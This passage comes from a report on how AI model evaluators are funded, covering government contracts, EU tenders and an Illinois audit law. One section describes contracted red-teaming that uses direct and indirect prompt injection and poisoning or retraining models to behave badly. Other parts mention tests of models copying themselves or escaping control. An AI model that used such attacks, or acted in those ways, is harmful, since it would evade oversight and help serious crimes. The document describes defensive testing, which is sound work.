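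These tests show that a company with venture investors can produce tests that concern poor people as well as banks, and publish unflattering results. The tests may also help Vals's business, since it uses them to introduce itself to governments. But Vals says it produced the benefits test for the public good, and its main index covers finance, programming, law and tax, weighting each sector by its share of the American economy. If Vals had to cut costs, a test for people on food benefits would probably be easier to drop than one for investment banks.

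Vals has also begun to test for more extreme risks. It has released an index of models' ability to improve AI systems with CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI. CoreWeave's customers include the kind of company whose models might score well on the index, so here too, readers would benefit from knowing who paid.

### What appears under the testers' own names

Irregular's own publications are mostly about methods and defences. They include a white paper with Anthropic on protecting data while a model is using it, and research with RAND on how to stop thieves from copying models. Sequoia says that the British government and Anthropic both use SOLVE, Irregular's system for scoring hacking tasks. Kovacs also mentions several papers on Claude and ChatGPT in *Irregular Raises $80 Million for AI Security Testing Lab*.

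Irregular's results for particular models often reach the public through the developer. OpenAI included some of them in its system cards for o3, o4-mini and GPT-5, and approved a longer report on GPT-5.

Vals has more freedom because it mainly ranks models that anyone can use, so it can publish a bad score even if the developer leaves it out of its system card. On 6 October 2026, Vals AI's *AI Benchmarks for Real-World Tasks* listed the best model from each of 17 developers, with scores ranging from 68.9% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 8.9% for Inception's Mercury 2.5.

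| | Irregular | Vals AI |
|---|---|---|
| Under its own name | Methods, research and some reports on models | Rankings of released models; studies of social questions |
| In developers' system cards | Results of tests before release | Scores that the developer chooses to cite |
| Usually private | Other findings about unreleased models | Test questions and results of customers' own tests |

Vals can't publish everything either. Once a model is on sale, Vals's public ranking limits how far the developer can mislead people by quoting only its best private results. The ranking is little help with dangerous abilities that matter before release. Irregular tests for such abilities, and it can publish only what its clients' terms allow.

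After the incidents in the summer, the AI Security Institute published its own account of what had gone wrong in its tests, while the public learned the details of Irregular's case mainly from Irregular's customers. When Martin asked in August whether other clients had had the same problem, Irregular's spokesperson would not give further details. Irregular may have had a duty of confidentiality to those clients, but the organisations whose systems were at risk also had an interest in the answer.

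### When a developer buys a tester

Venture firms eventually have to return money to their own investors, usually by selling their shares on the stock market or selling the whole company. An AI developer is a natural buyer for a company that tests models, because it already knows the staff and could use their tools every day.

OpenAI has bought Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI applications, and the networking company Cisco now owns another testing firm, Galileo. LayerLens' *The Company That Builds the Agent Should Not Grade Its Homework* counts four of six major suppliers of evaluation tools as owned by companies that sell AI platforms. LayerLens competes with these suppliers and would gain if customers stopped trusting them, so its choice of six deserves some caution.

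Promptfoo's sale to OpenAI creates a more serious conflict of interest than Galileo's to Cisco, which doesn't develop frontier models. A business that uses Promptfoo to compare OpenAI's model with Anthropic's now relies on a tool owned by one of the competitors. OpenAI might never interfere with the results, but customers would find it hard to confirm that.

Selling Irregular to a developer would do more damage. If OpenAI bought it, Anthropic and Google would probably stop giving it unreleased models, and might worry about how much its staff already knew about their weaknesses. Irregular would become an excellent internal security team for OpenAI, and the other developers would find it hard to replace as an outside tester.

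Developers can also gain influence by buying only part of a company, as Meta did with Scale AI. Goldman reports that RunSybil's investors include the Anthology Fund, which belongs to Anthropic and Menlo Ventures, as well as individuals from OpenAI and Google. RunSybil tests businesses' software, so these investments don't create an obvious conflict today, but they would if it began to test Claude.

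Founders who hope to sell their company to an AI developer have a reason to keep that developer happy, even if no sale happens. Neither Irregular nor Vals mentioned any protection against such a sale when it announced its funding. Apollo, by contrast, has a mission director who could object to a sale, though he couldn't block one alone.

A high valuation makes the problem worse because it reduces the number of possible buyers. Many organizations could afford a tester worth $20 million, including consulting firms and universities' spin-off funds. At $1.5 billion, the most likely buyers are large technology companies, big security firms and the developers themselves. OpenAI reportedly considered paying more than three times that amount for Goodfire.

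## The UK and US government institutes as customers and funders

The UK and the US each have a government institute that tests frontier models with outside help. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) pays for this help through contracts, grants, bounties and prizes. The US institute has about an eighth of AISI's budget, and some of its partners appear to work unpaid.

### What AISI buys

AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which publishes notices of its contracts. The table shows seven of them.

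| Supplier | Work | Period | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern Labs (now Irregular) | Hacking tests, safeguards, advice | February–April 2024 | £293,151 |
| Pattern Labs | Attacks on safeguards, and defences | September 2024–June 2025 | £459,875 |
| Smarter Society | Running a fund for outside tests | October 2024–March 2025 | £2,300,000 |
| Faculty | Mapping ways past safeguards | November 2024–March 2025 | £298,630 |
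| Capgemini | Helping to contract builders of tests | December 2024–March 2025 | £1,875,000 |
| Rethink Priorities UK | Tests of hacking and autonomous action | From July 2025 | £5,000,000 |
| RAND Europe | Monitoring AI risks to infrastructure | January–July 2026 | £348,959 |

Two of these suppliers were intermediaries. According to Contracts Finder (2025), a government website for such notices, Smarter Society administered a fund with which AISI hoped to "massively increase" its collection of tests. Capgemini, a large consulting firm, supported AISI's plan to contract a series of partners to develop tests, according to another notice (Contracts Finder, 2025). The two intermediaries together received about 40% of the money in the table. The notices don't show how much of it reached the people who built the tests.

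A small evaluator may find it easier to work for an intermediary than to bid for a government contract, but the public then can't see what it earned. Details of the intermediary's own contract can also take months to appear. The department published Smarter Society's notice six months after the work ended.

The largest contract, with Rethink Priorities UK, attracted 18 bids, 13 of them from small or medium-sized organisations, according to Find Tender's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities of AI* (2025). Quality counted for 70% of the score and price for 20%, so a good specialist could beat a cheaper rival. The department first estimated the contract at £2.5 million, half its final value. The nonprofit Rethink Priorities was still Apollo's fiscal sponsor at the time, but the notice doesn't name the team that would do the work.

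The smaller contracts cover narrower subjects. Faculty, which Anthropic later hired as an embedded evaluator, was to map the weak points of commercial models and their safeguards (Contracts Finder, 2024). The infrastructure contract (Contracts Finder, 2026) went to RAND Europe, according to Stotles' *CNI Monitoring*. For chemistry and biology, AISI buys questions, grading guides and human experts' scores (Stotles, *AISI ChemBio*).

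### The second Pattern Labs contract

Pattern Labs had already worked for AISI when it won the larger of its two contracts. The first began in February 2024 at £195,434, and the price rose by half when the department extended it to late April, according to Contracts Finder (2024). The department awarded it without a competition. A Find a Tender notice from the same month justifies such an award on the grounds that only Pattern Labs could supply the services "owing to technical reasons".

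For the second contract, the department used a list of pre-approved suppliers, from which it can buy directly or after a short competition. The notice on Contracts Finder (2024) gives a closing date of 6 June 2024 and a start date of 17 September. The contract lasted six months, and AISI could extend it by three. The price of £459,875 is about £51,000 a month over the full nine months.

The contract, as quoted by PublicTechnology, required Pattern Labs to agree the scope of the work with AISI's researchers and write a plan in the first month. After that, it had to deliver a steady supply of attacks on AI models, defences against those attacks and experiments to measure both, and meet an AISI researcher every week. It also had to compile sets of requests that a model should refuse, such as requests to write malicious code.

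The attacks included direct prompt injection, in which a user types instructions meant to override a model's rules, and indirect prompt injection, which hides the instructions in material the model reads. Others corrupted a model's training data or retrained the model to behave badly. The targets included the models behind ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama 2. AISI wanted to know whether an attacker could get help with serious crimes such as making chemical weapons, committing fraud or interfering in elections. It excluded attacks that only interrupt a service or steal users' data.

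The notice doesn't state who owns the results or whether Pattern Labs may publish them. It describes the supplier as producing the reports, code and data "for AISI", which suggests that AISI could at least use them freely. Pattern Labs also designs defences for developers, so if it kept the right to reuse the attacks, the contract also helped to pay for its product research. Otherwise, the £459,875 had to cover the whole cost of the work.

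AISI and Irregular later published a joint study of computing budgets in hacking tests, so AISI doesn't object to publication in principle. But the study is weak evidence about the terms of the 2024 contract. Working attacks are dangerous to publish, so a good contract might restrict their publication even if nobody wanted to protect a developer.

### Grants, bounties and prizes

AISI's Challenge Fund offered grants of £50,000 to £200,000 for research on AI security. UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches Challenge Fund* gives the total as £5 million, enough for 25 maximum-size grants. Only universities and nonprofits could apply, according to UK AISI's *Grants*, so companies such as Irregular were ineligible. The fund opened in March 2025 and closed to applications on 1 August (Contracts Finder, 2025).

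An earlier programme, the Systemic Safety Grants, dealt with the risks of using AI in places such as hospitals, banks and power grids. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* reports that the government initially committed £4 million and planned to increase this to £8.5 million. UK AISI's *Strengthening AI Resilience* announced 20 grants of up to £200,000, so that round cost at most the initial £4 million. The grants paid for research on making society more resilient, and testing models was at most part of that research.

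The bounty programme bought tests directly from whoever could build them. In late 2024, UK AISI asked for tests of whether models could carry out risky tasks on their own, such as copying themselves across the internet. Applicants first submitted a design. If AISI approved the design, they received £2,000 for computing and built the test. AISI paid for the finished work only if it met the criteria. The usual rate was £100 to £200 per hour of development, or £3,000 to £15,000 for a successful test.

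This arrangement puts most of the risk on the builder. A builder who spends 75 hours on a test that AISI then rejects keeps only the money for computing. An enthusiast with another job may accept that risk, but an evaluator with salaries to pay would need several successes a month for the income to make a noticeable difference.

AISI also sponsors competitions run by Gray Swan, a company that organises public attempts to break AI models. In Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge*, which ran for four weeks in March and April 2025, contestants attacked AI agents without knowing which models the agents used. AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind sponsored the $171,800 in prizes, and experts from the British and American institutes acted as judges. Gray Swan reports that 161 of the thousands of contestants won money, an average of about $1,070 each. The top ten also got fast-tracked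 job interviews at Gray Swan and AISI.

The prizes go to individual attackers, so they don't show what Gray Swan earns. But Gray Swan now does this work regularly. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, describes a similar contest that Gray Swan built with both institutes and several developers. Gray Swan held it six times between late 2025 and August 2026.

### What the American institute pays for

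The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Department of Commerce. It started as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and by October 2026 was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) gives the US institute's allocation as $10 million a year. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* counts about $15 million for 2026 because it includes half of a two-year government loan. (Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving.) The full $10 million would fund about one and a half of the 20-person testers in the earlier illustration, which cost $6.6 million a year each.

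The US institute pays for some of its outside work. In September 2025 NIST ordered tests of frontier models' hacking abilities from the contractor Analygence, for up to $2,095,338 over one year. Only small businesses could compete, and NIST received two bids, according to HigherGov. Intelligence Community News' *NIST CAISI awards Signature Science BOA* describes a second arrangement, with the contractor Signature Science, for chemical and biological benchmarks worth up to $3 million. Signature Science also helped SecureBio build virology tasks that Anthropic used. It lists red teaming among its services, in which its experts pose as someone trying to get dangerous help from a model.

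The second arrangement is a basic ordering agreement, which sets the terms for future orders but doesn't oblige the government to place any. NIST also planned to sign several such agreements, so Signature Science might earn much less than $3 million. Bidding was also risky, because NIST reserved the right to cancel the process if it couldn't obtain the necessary approvals. G2Xchange's *DEVELOP EVALUATIONS AND BENCHMARKS FOR ASSESSING CHEMICAL AND BIOLOGICAL CAPABILITIES OF AI* reproduces the notice, which warned that the government would not refund the cost of preparing a bid.

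These two arrangements could be worth at most $5.1 million. Other partners work under cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs). Under US law, a federal laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but it can't pay the partner. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announced one with OpenMined, a nonprofit whose software lets organisations run computations together while keeping their data private. The software could eventually help a tester keep its questions secret from a developer. OpenMined has to fund its share of the work from other sources.

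NIST also runs a consortium of about 280 organisations that advise on how to measure AI. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that NIST has published no records of the consortium's meetings or achievements. There is no public total for the institute's paid and unpaid outside work, but the known cases suggest that it pays specialists to build tests of hacking, chemistry and biology, and relies on unpaid agreements for research partnerships and access to the models.

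### Scale AI

In February 2025 the US AI Safety Institute chose Scale AI as the first outside evaluator authorised to assess models on its behalf, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. Scale's main business is supplying training data for AI. Scale and the institute would jointly design tests in subjects such as mathematics, reasoning and coding. Any developer could then have Scale test its model and decide whether to share the results with government institutes around the world.

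Scale AI argued that the arrangement would save governments the expense of building their own testing systems. Its announcement mentions no payment by either side. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the partnership as a collaborative research agreement, so the government probably paid Scale nothing. Scale gained an official endorsement, which could help it attract developers as customers. A nonprofit evaluator could also have used the endorsement, but it would have needed a donor to fund the work required to earn it.

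Four months later, Meta bought almost half of Scale for about $14 billion and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. A frontier model developer now owned part of the government's chosen evaluator. Meta's competitors had a reason not to send Scale their unreleased models, and a good score from Scale for a Meta model would have been less convincing.

The partnership nevertheless continued. In October 2026 Scale published its first benchmark from it, DualChem, which is meant to help government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. It came out 20 months after the agreement and covers a subject that Scale's original announcement hadn't mentioned. A benchmark is easier to defend than an assessment of a particular model, because other people can use it without relying on Scale's judgement.

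The government was not paying Scale, so their agreement could continue without officials having to decide whether to fund a company that Meta partly owned.

### How good is government money?

Government awards vary widely in how long they could fund a small evaluator. At $1.30 to the pound, the £5 million for Rethink Priorities UK would cover the 20-person tester's costs for almost a year. Analygence's order would cover them for almost four months, Pattern Labs' second contract for 33 days, the largest Challenge Fund grant for two weeks, and a £15,000 bounty for about a day.

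The money can also arrive late. AISI pays Challenge Fund grants monthly in arrears, after the recipient reports on its progress, and pays in advance only in exceptional circumstances. If a nonprofit won £200,000 for ten months' work and each payment arrived a month after the work it covered, the nonprofit would spend £40,000 before receiving the first £20,000. On the same terms, a supplier with a one-year, £5 million contract would spend more than £800,000 before its first payment. An evaluator with small reserves might have to decline a contract that would have made it more financially secure.

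Applicants also have to wait for a decision. About 15 weeks passed between the closing date for Pattern Labs' second contract and the start of work, and AISI promised Challenge Fund applicants an answer within 12 weeks. Firms that win contracts may then have to rush the work. The contracts with Smarter Society, Faculty and Capgemini all ended on 31 March 2025, the last day of the British government's financial year. Faculty had 20 weeks and Capgemini less than 15, and jobs that short favour firms with spare staff.

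Security rules are a further obstacle in the United States. The US institute employs only US citizens, according to NIST. Its agreements with developers allow testing in classified settings. An outside firm needs staff with security clearance to take part in classified work, and clearance is normally open only to citizens. An evaluator that recruits internationally may have few staff who qualify, and those who do won't be able to publish what they learn from classified work.

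### Changes of government and priority

Britain's AISI has been fairly stable so far. A Conservative government set it up in 2023, and Labour won the general election in July 2024, after the closing date for Pattern Labs' second contract but before the work started. The contract went ahead and larger ones followed. However, AISI replaced "Safety" in its name with "Security" in February 2025 to show its emphasis. An evaluator specialising in hacking could expect more work after that change, but it would have given one specialising in discrimination reason to worry.

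The American institute has changed more abruptly. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* reports that the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025, with new priorities that included American competitiveness and threats from foreign AI. In April 2026 the White House removed a new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic, where he had worked. His successor resigned after a few months. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* cited The Information in reporting plans to transfer three senior officials.

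With so much turnover, the official who ordered a test may be gone before the contractor delivers it.

FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* describes a bipartisan bill that would give the institute $20 million a year. The bill's sponsor, Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, thinks the institute will need nearly $100 million, but he withdrew an amendment for that amount. The allocation had been $10 million for three years in a row, so an evaluator would be unwise to hire people based only on a bill.

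### Does public money free testers from developers?

Government contracts can reduce a developer's influence over an evaluator. AISI paid Pattern Labs to attack models from OpenAI, Google and Meta, and none of those companies could have ended the contract over results it disliked.

The institutes also need developers' cooperation, because neither has direct regulatory power over them and both test unreleased models by agreement. In May 2026, NIST announced that the American institute had signed new agreements and renegotiated its earlier ones. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) lists the new partners as Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The institute had completed more than 40 evaluations, and developers often gave it models with weaker safeguards or none. A developer that found the institute too troublesome, or didn't trust its contractors, could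 stop giving it models.

Governments can penalize developers that refuse to cooperate with official testers. Transformer reports that in 2026 the American government imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models and delayed the release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A developer facing such decisions has a good reason to cooperate. However, the officials who could punish developers were in a different part of the government from those who knew what the models could do. Transformer found that the institute's evaluations had little influence on the decisions, which senior officials and business leaders fought over among themselves.

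AISI seems to have done better than the American institute with no more legal power. Transformer notes that OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models each list several vulnerabilities that AISI found, and none that the American institute found. Testers can evidently find faults with voluntary access, at least when they have enough staff and money. It is less clear how AISI would fare if it found something a developer badly wanted to hide.

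Some of the money UK AISI distributes also comes from developers. Its Alignment Project funds research on keeping AI systems under human control, with grants of £50,000 to £1 million in 2025. UK AISI names Anthropic among the project's backers. OpenAI is providing £5.6 million of the £27 million available, according to a government announcement that Granted AI reproduces. An evaluator that refuses money from developers would have to check the source of a grant from UK AISI.

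Public money also doesn't guarantee publication. In June 2026 the Trump administration stopped the American institute from publishing its assessments of models, and in November the Associated Press reported that the institute still wasn't publishing its research. Critics told the AP that findings could be altered or toned down to please the technology industry, though others thought closer ties to the White House might bring the institute more influence and money. A contractor that finds a danger in an American model can still report it to the institute, but the public may never hear about it.

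## The European AI Office's contracts for outside testing

The British and American institutes can test unreleased models only if developers agree. The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, has stronger powers. It enforces the rules for general-purpose models in the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. Article 92 of the Act lets the Commission demand access to a model to evaluate it, and the Commission can fine a developer that refuses. In 2025 the Office set out to hire people who know how to test models, because it needs them to use these powers.

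### Six lots

The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, divides the work into six separate contracts, called lots. Five each cover one kind of risk, and the sixth pays for software and cloud infrastructure for testing AI agents. BABL AI's *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring* reports that the money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, which funds digital technology across the EU.

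The preliminary notice in spring 2025 estimated the contracts' total value at €9.08 million, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. The Commission raised its estimate to €9.33 million by July, when it opened the competition, according to the Romanian tender database licitatia.ro's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). A procurement consultant's LessWrong post, *Your AI Safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, breaks down the earlier figure by lot. Both estimates predate the bidding, so the final prices may differ.

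| Lot | Subject | Early estimate | Share | Known contractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | €1.80 million | 20% | FAR.AI, SecureBio, SaferAI and three subcontractors |
| 2 | Hacking | €2.00 million | 22% | Not identified |
| 3 | Loss of control | €1.80 million | 20% | Probably METR |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | €1.20 million | 13% | FAR.AI, as a subcontractor |
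| 5 | Sociotechnical risks | €1.20 million | 13% | Technopolis Group and partners |
| 6 | Software for testing agents | €1.08 million | 12% | Not identified |

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that studies how to defeat AI safeguards, leads the three-year work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. According to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026), SecureBio contributes knowledge of biological threats and SaferAI contributes experience in modelling risks. The subcontractors are GovAI, which will help describe the threats; Nemesys Insights, which specialises in CBRN weapons; and Equistamp, which builds tests. SecureBio calls this its second major government contract for biological tests, after one from the American institute.

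Technopolis Group, a consulting firm, holds the contract lot on sociotechnical risks, meaning broad social harms such as discrimination and threats to free speech. Its *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office* (2026) names TNO, Algorithm Audit, Wik-Consult and Spark as collaborators, along with academics from Leiden and Oxford. The work began in January 2026 and runs to the end of 2028.

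METR reports a "technical assistance contract" with the Office on methods for assessing loss of control. The subject and wording match Lot 3, but METR does not give the lot or the sum. Even if METR received the whole €1.8 million over three years, that would be about $690,000 a year at $1.15 to the euro. Under the assumptions used earlier, METR might spend $21 million a year, and the contract would cover roughly 3% of that. This fits METR's description of the contract as a small part of its income.

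The consultant complained in the LessWrong post that contracts like these usually go to "the same standard consultants", who know the paperwork but not the subject. The known results are more mixed. A specialist nonprofit leads on weapons, while a general consultancy with specialists on its team leads on social harms.

### Turning a legal risk into paid work

The AI Act requires the developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". This term is too abstract to test directly, so the contractors have to turn each type of risk into something measurable.

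The contractors start by holding workshops with the AI Office to describe how the harm might happen and decide how much danger is too much. They then build new tests and fit existing public ones into the same framework. They also write a standard procedure and a reporting template so that the Office can assess different models in the same way. The Office can order more complex work, including red teaming and uplift studies, which measure how much better people do a task with a model's help. The contractors also brief the Office regularly on new models and incidents.

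Suppose a workshop on chemical weapons chooses a scenario where a chemistry graduate with no laboratory experience tries to make a toxic substance. The participants might agree that a model is too dangerous if it raises the graduate's chance of success from 5% to 15%. The contractors could then ask two groups of graduates to plan a harmless synthesis of similar difficulty, with only one group using the model. If that group did much better, the Office would have evidence to justify action under Article 93, which allows the Commission to ask the developer to add protections or restrict the model's availability.

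The threshold in this invented example matters more than any single test. If the limit were 25%, the same result would call for no action. The Office takes part in the workshops and makes the legal decisions, but it will rely heavily on its contractors' advice about where to set such limits. A small evaluator therefore has far more influence than one would expect from its share of €9 million.

### Which risks get the money

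Excluding software, 70% of the money in the early estimates goes to weapons, hacking and loss of control, and 30% to manipulation and social harms. So the Commission, like the philanthropists who fund most nonprofit evaluators, puts most of its money into catastrophic risks. But it also reserves €1.2 million for social harms, which have few dedicated funders. That is a modest sum for a lot that has to cover discrimination, free speech, public health and more.

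Tests for loss of control have far fewer commercial buyers than hacking tests, yet the estimated funding for the two differs by only €200,000. The Commission is therefore paying for work that the market mostly doesn't fund.

The estimates depend partly on what each test costs, so a larger estimate doesn't necessarily mean the Commission considers that risk more serious. A study of whether a model helps people with laboratory work needs experts, volunteers and safety precautions, while a study of manipulation might need only volunteers and conversations.

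All the lots are small for the work they cover. The July total is about €3.1 million a year over three years, a little over half the annual spending of the 20-person tester in the earlier illustration. Hacking and loss of control were together estimated at €3.8 million, while the British AISI's single contract with Rethink Priorities UK, on hacking and autonomous action, is worth about €5.7 million.

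The members of a consortium also have to share the money. If the six organisations in Lot 1 split €1.8 million equally, each would get €100,000 a year, less than half the cost of one researcher in the earlier illustrations. The actual shares are surely unequal, but the contract can't be the main source of income for many of them.

### What a small bidder needs

The LessWrong consultant advises organisations with fewer than 15 people to bid with a partner, and says that those with 15 to 50 might manage alone and those with more than 50 and over three years of history can apply alone. These are one adviser's rules of thumb, written to encourage bids, but they suggest that much of the field would need help. The consultant also tells bidders to have at least one significant earlier project to cite, which makes a first contract the hardest to win.

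EU procurement rules limit how much of an obstacle a minimum turnover can be. A buyer normally can't require annual turnover of more than twice the contract's estimated yearly value. For a lot worth €1.8 million over three years, the buyer could require at most €1.2 million. METR could meet that easily, but a new group of four researchers probably couldn't.

Joining a consortium avoids some of these problems but creates others. The partners in a joint bid are normally liable together, so if one collapses, the rest have to finish its work. A subcontractor usually avoids that liability, but the lead contractor sets the subcontractor's pay and deals with the Commission on its behalf.

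Subcontracting may also be the easiest way for evaluators outside the EU to take part. Asked about foreign bidders, the LessWrong consultant said that eligibility seemed to depend on the country, and that subcontractors would only need to pass sanctions and exclusion checks. This answer came from an AI-generated summary of the tender, so it may be wrong. American and British organisations took part in Lot 1.

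Small organisations have to find time for the paperwork. The European Commission's *Call for tenders EC-CNECT/2025/OP/0095*, a separate tender for chatbots from the same directorate, required bidders to list their subcontractors, supply letters committing them to the work and declare any conflicts of interest. A large consultancy employs people who do this every week, but an evaluator may have to take a researcher off a test to do it.

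Bidders for the AI safety tender had 46 days, from 10 July to 25 August 2025, during the European summer holidays. The consultant's free webinar for AI safety groups was one week before the deadline. Groups that had followed the preliminary notice could prepare sooner. The Office had also already met many specialists at workshops in December 2024 and April 2025, from which it formed a Network of Evaluators. A newcomer who first heard of the tender in August had little chance of finding partners and writing a good bid.

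Winners then waited more than four months for the work to begin. If the Commission paid Lot 1 in equal yearly instalments after accepting each year's work, the consortium would have to spend €600,000 before receiving anything. An advance would help, but public buyers can require a bank guarantee in return, and a bank may be reluctant to guarantee a nonprofit with little property.

### Working for the regulator and the regulated

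SecureBio helps the Office judge whether models are dangerous and also works for developers, including OpenAI. So the Commission evidently doesn't exclude every evaluator that works for the companies it supervises.

A complete ban would be hard to defend now because it would rule out many of the people who have tested unreleased models. But SecureBio has a conflict of interest if it helps set the limit for biological danger, because that limit may apply to models it helped protect. A lenient limit could make its earlier work look better and avoid upsetting its clients.

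METR takes no fees from developers, so it has less to lose financially than SecureBio. It could still lose access if its advice to the Commission led to restrictions on a model.

EU procurement rules allow the Commission to reject a bidder whose other interests would harm its work on the contract, and contractors normally have to report conflicts that arise later. A sensible rule for this tender would bar contractors from working on their own clients' models and require each consortium to publish a list of those clients. Neither FAR.AI nor Technopolis explains in its announcements how its consortium will handle such conflicts.

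The Office is considering the independence of evaluators that developers hire under the EU's code of practice. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to an online workshop, planned for July, on standards for these evaluators. The call excludes independent experts whom the Commission itself may appoint to evaluate models. It would be odd if evaluators had to meet a stricter standard to work for a developer such as OpenAI than to advise the authority that regulates it.

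### Private tests and private findings

The tender notice requires new tests to be "private to the Commission". As with SecureBio's own secret tests, this makes cheating harder but stops outside scientists from checking the tests' quality.

The Commission's standard contracts generally give the EU ownership of what a contractor produces for it. A contractor therefore can't count on selling these tests again, the way SecureBio sells benchmarks built partly with grants, so the contract has to cover the full cost of making them. A bidder that offers a low price in the hope of reusing the work later may lose money.

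The tasks in the notice produce tools, reports and briefings for the Office, with no mention of a public report. This is reasonable because the Office may have to build a legal case against a developer, and because early publication could help people misuse a model. But the arrangement does little for an evaluator that wants credit for its discoveries, or for customers who want to know which models are risky.

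An evaluator that finds something alarming can at least report it to an authority with the power to act. But the public depends on the Commission to disclose the danger, and officials may prefer to settle the matter privately with the company.

### After 2028

The power to enforce the rules for advanced models took effect on 2 August 2026, according to a European Commission press release. By then the contractors had been working for about seven months. No second tender for testing was publicly known that autumn. The existing contracts allow the Office to order extra evaluations when it needs them, so its first investigations could create more work for current contractors without a new tender.

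Any new testing contract might well concern hacking. A July 2026 plan on AI and cybersecurity, in the Council of the EU's records, treats cyber misuse as a systemic risk of the most advanced models, and that summer's incidents gave the Commission more reason to worry about it.

Recruitment is the clearest sign of expansion so far. The European Commission (2026) invites applications for an estimated 40 enforcement jobs at the Office in 2027, some for technology specialists. If each job cost €100,000 a year, the total would be €4 million a year, more than the roughly €3.1 million a year the Office expected to spend on the six lots. The jobs depend on the 2027 budget and the EU's long-term budget for 2028–2034, and the Commission may postpone or cancel them.

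Those employees could make outside testers more useful, because they would know what to order and could spot a weak report. They could also replace some of the testers. The Commission will have the private tests, procedures and reporting templates, so it could run routine evaluations itself once the contracts end. It would still need specialists to write new tests as models become too capable for the old ones, and it would have to pay enough to keep them. Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, has warned that national regulators are already losing experts to technology companies that pay better.

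The contracts give an evaluator three years of income, which is longer than most grants last, and no developer can cancel them. But the known end dates fall around the end of 2028 or early 2029, so a group such as FAR.AI, which works on two lots, could lose both payments at about the same time. Money for the next tender would have to come from a long-term budget that politicians are still negotiating, and past contractors would have to compete again.

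## Laws that oblige developers to buy outside testing

The European Commission's testing contracts depend on a budget that politicians can cut. A law can create work for outside evaluators with almost no public money by requiring developers to buy it. As of autumn 2026, Illinois was the only American state with such a law for frontier developers. It requires a yearly audit of whether the developer follows the rules, which is different from testing the developer's models.

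### Illinois: a yearly audit from 2028

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) in July 2026. It covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. From 1 January 2028, each must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance. A company that qualifies later has 90 days to comply.

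Most of the duties the auditor checks are procedural. A developer must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The Act defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. They include a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out cyberattacks unsupervised or escaping control. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" and explains any material deviations. It also assesses internal controls, including whether senior staff have the authority to carry out the framework.

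The developer chooses and pays the auditor. The fee can't depend on the result, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The Act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether a joint business like Accenture's with Anthropic would count. The audit report must disclose any conflicts of interest that the people who worked on it have.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency agency and attorney general. The developer makes its own redactions to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must describe and justify them as far as those concerns allow. It therefore can't withhold an unfavorable report, as it could under many voluntary agreements. But the Act doesn't give the auditor a right to publish anything independently.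 The developer may also require confidentiality and restrict note-taking and copying, which could make it hard for an auditor to defend its findings in a dispute.

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) puts the maximum penalty at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Failing to have the audit done counts as a violation. A $3 million penalty is only 0.6% of the annual revenue of the smallest company covered.

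OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the law. According to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, lawmakers responded to concerns from Anthropic and others by amending the bill to clarify who could be an auditor, what the audit should include and how to protect confidential information.

### The European code and its exceptions

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closer to requiring tests of models. Developers that sign its safety chapter agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most advanced models, in addition to the tests they run themselves.

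A developer may skip the outside test if the new model is at least as safe as a comparable one that has already gone through the code's risk assessment. It may also skip the test if it searched early for qualified evaluators and could not appoint any, though it must then allow for the added uncertainty. This second exception gives the funding of small evaluators some legal importance. If there are too few of them, or if they turn down jobs that allow only four days with a model, developers can truthfully report that they found no evaluator and skip the test.

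NPR describes outside testing under EU law as a recommendation, not a requirement. That is fair, because developers don't have to sign the code, and those that don't can try to show in other ways that they comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign choose their own evaluators, agree fees with them, and report to the AI Office on each model. They include any available outside reports, but the public may see only a summary.

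### No audit duty in New York

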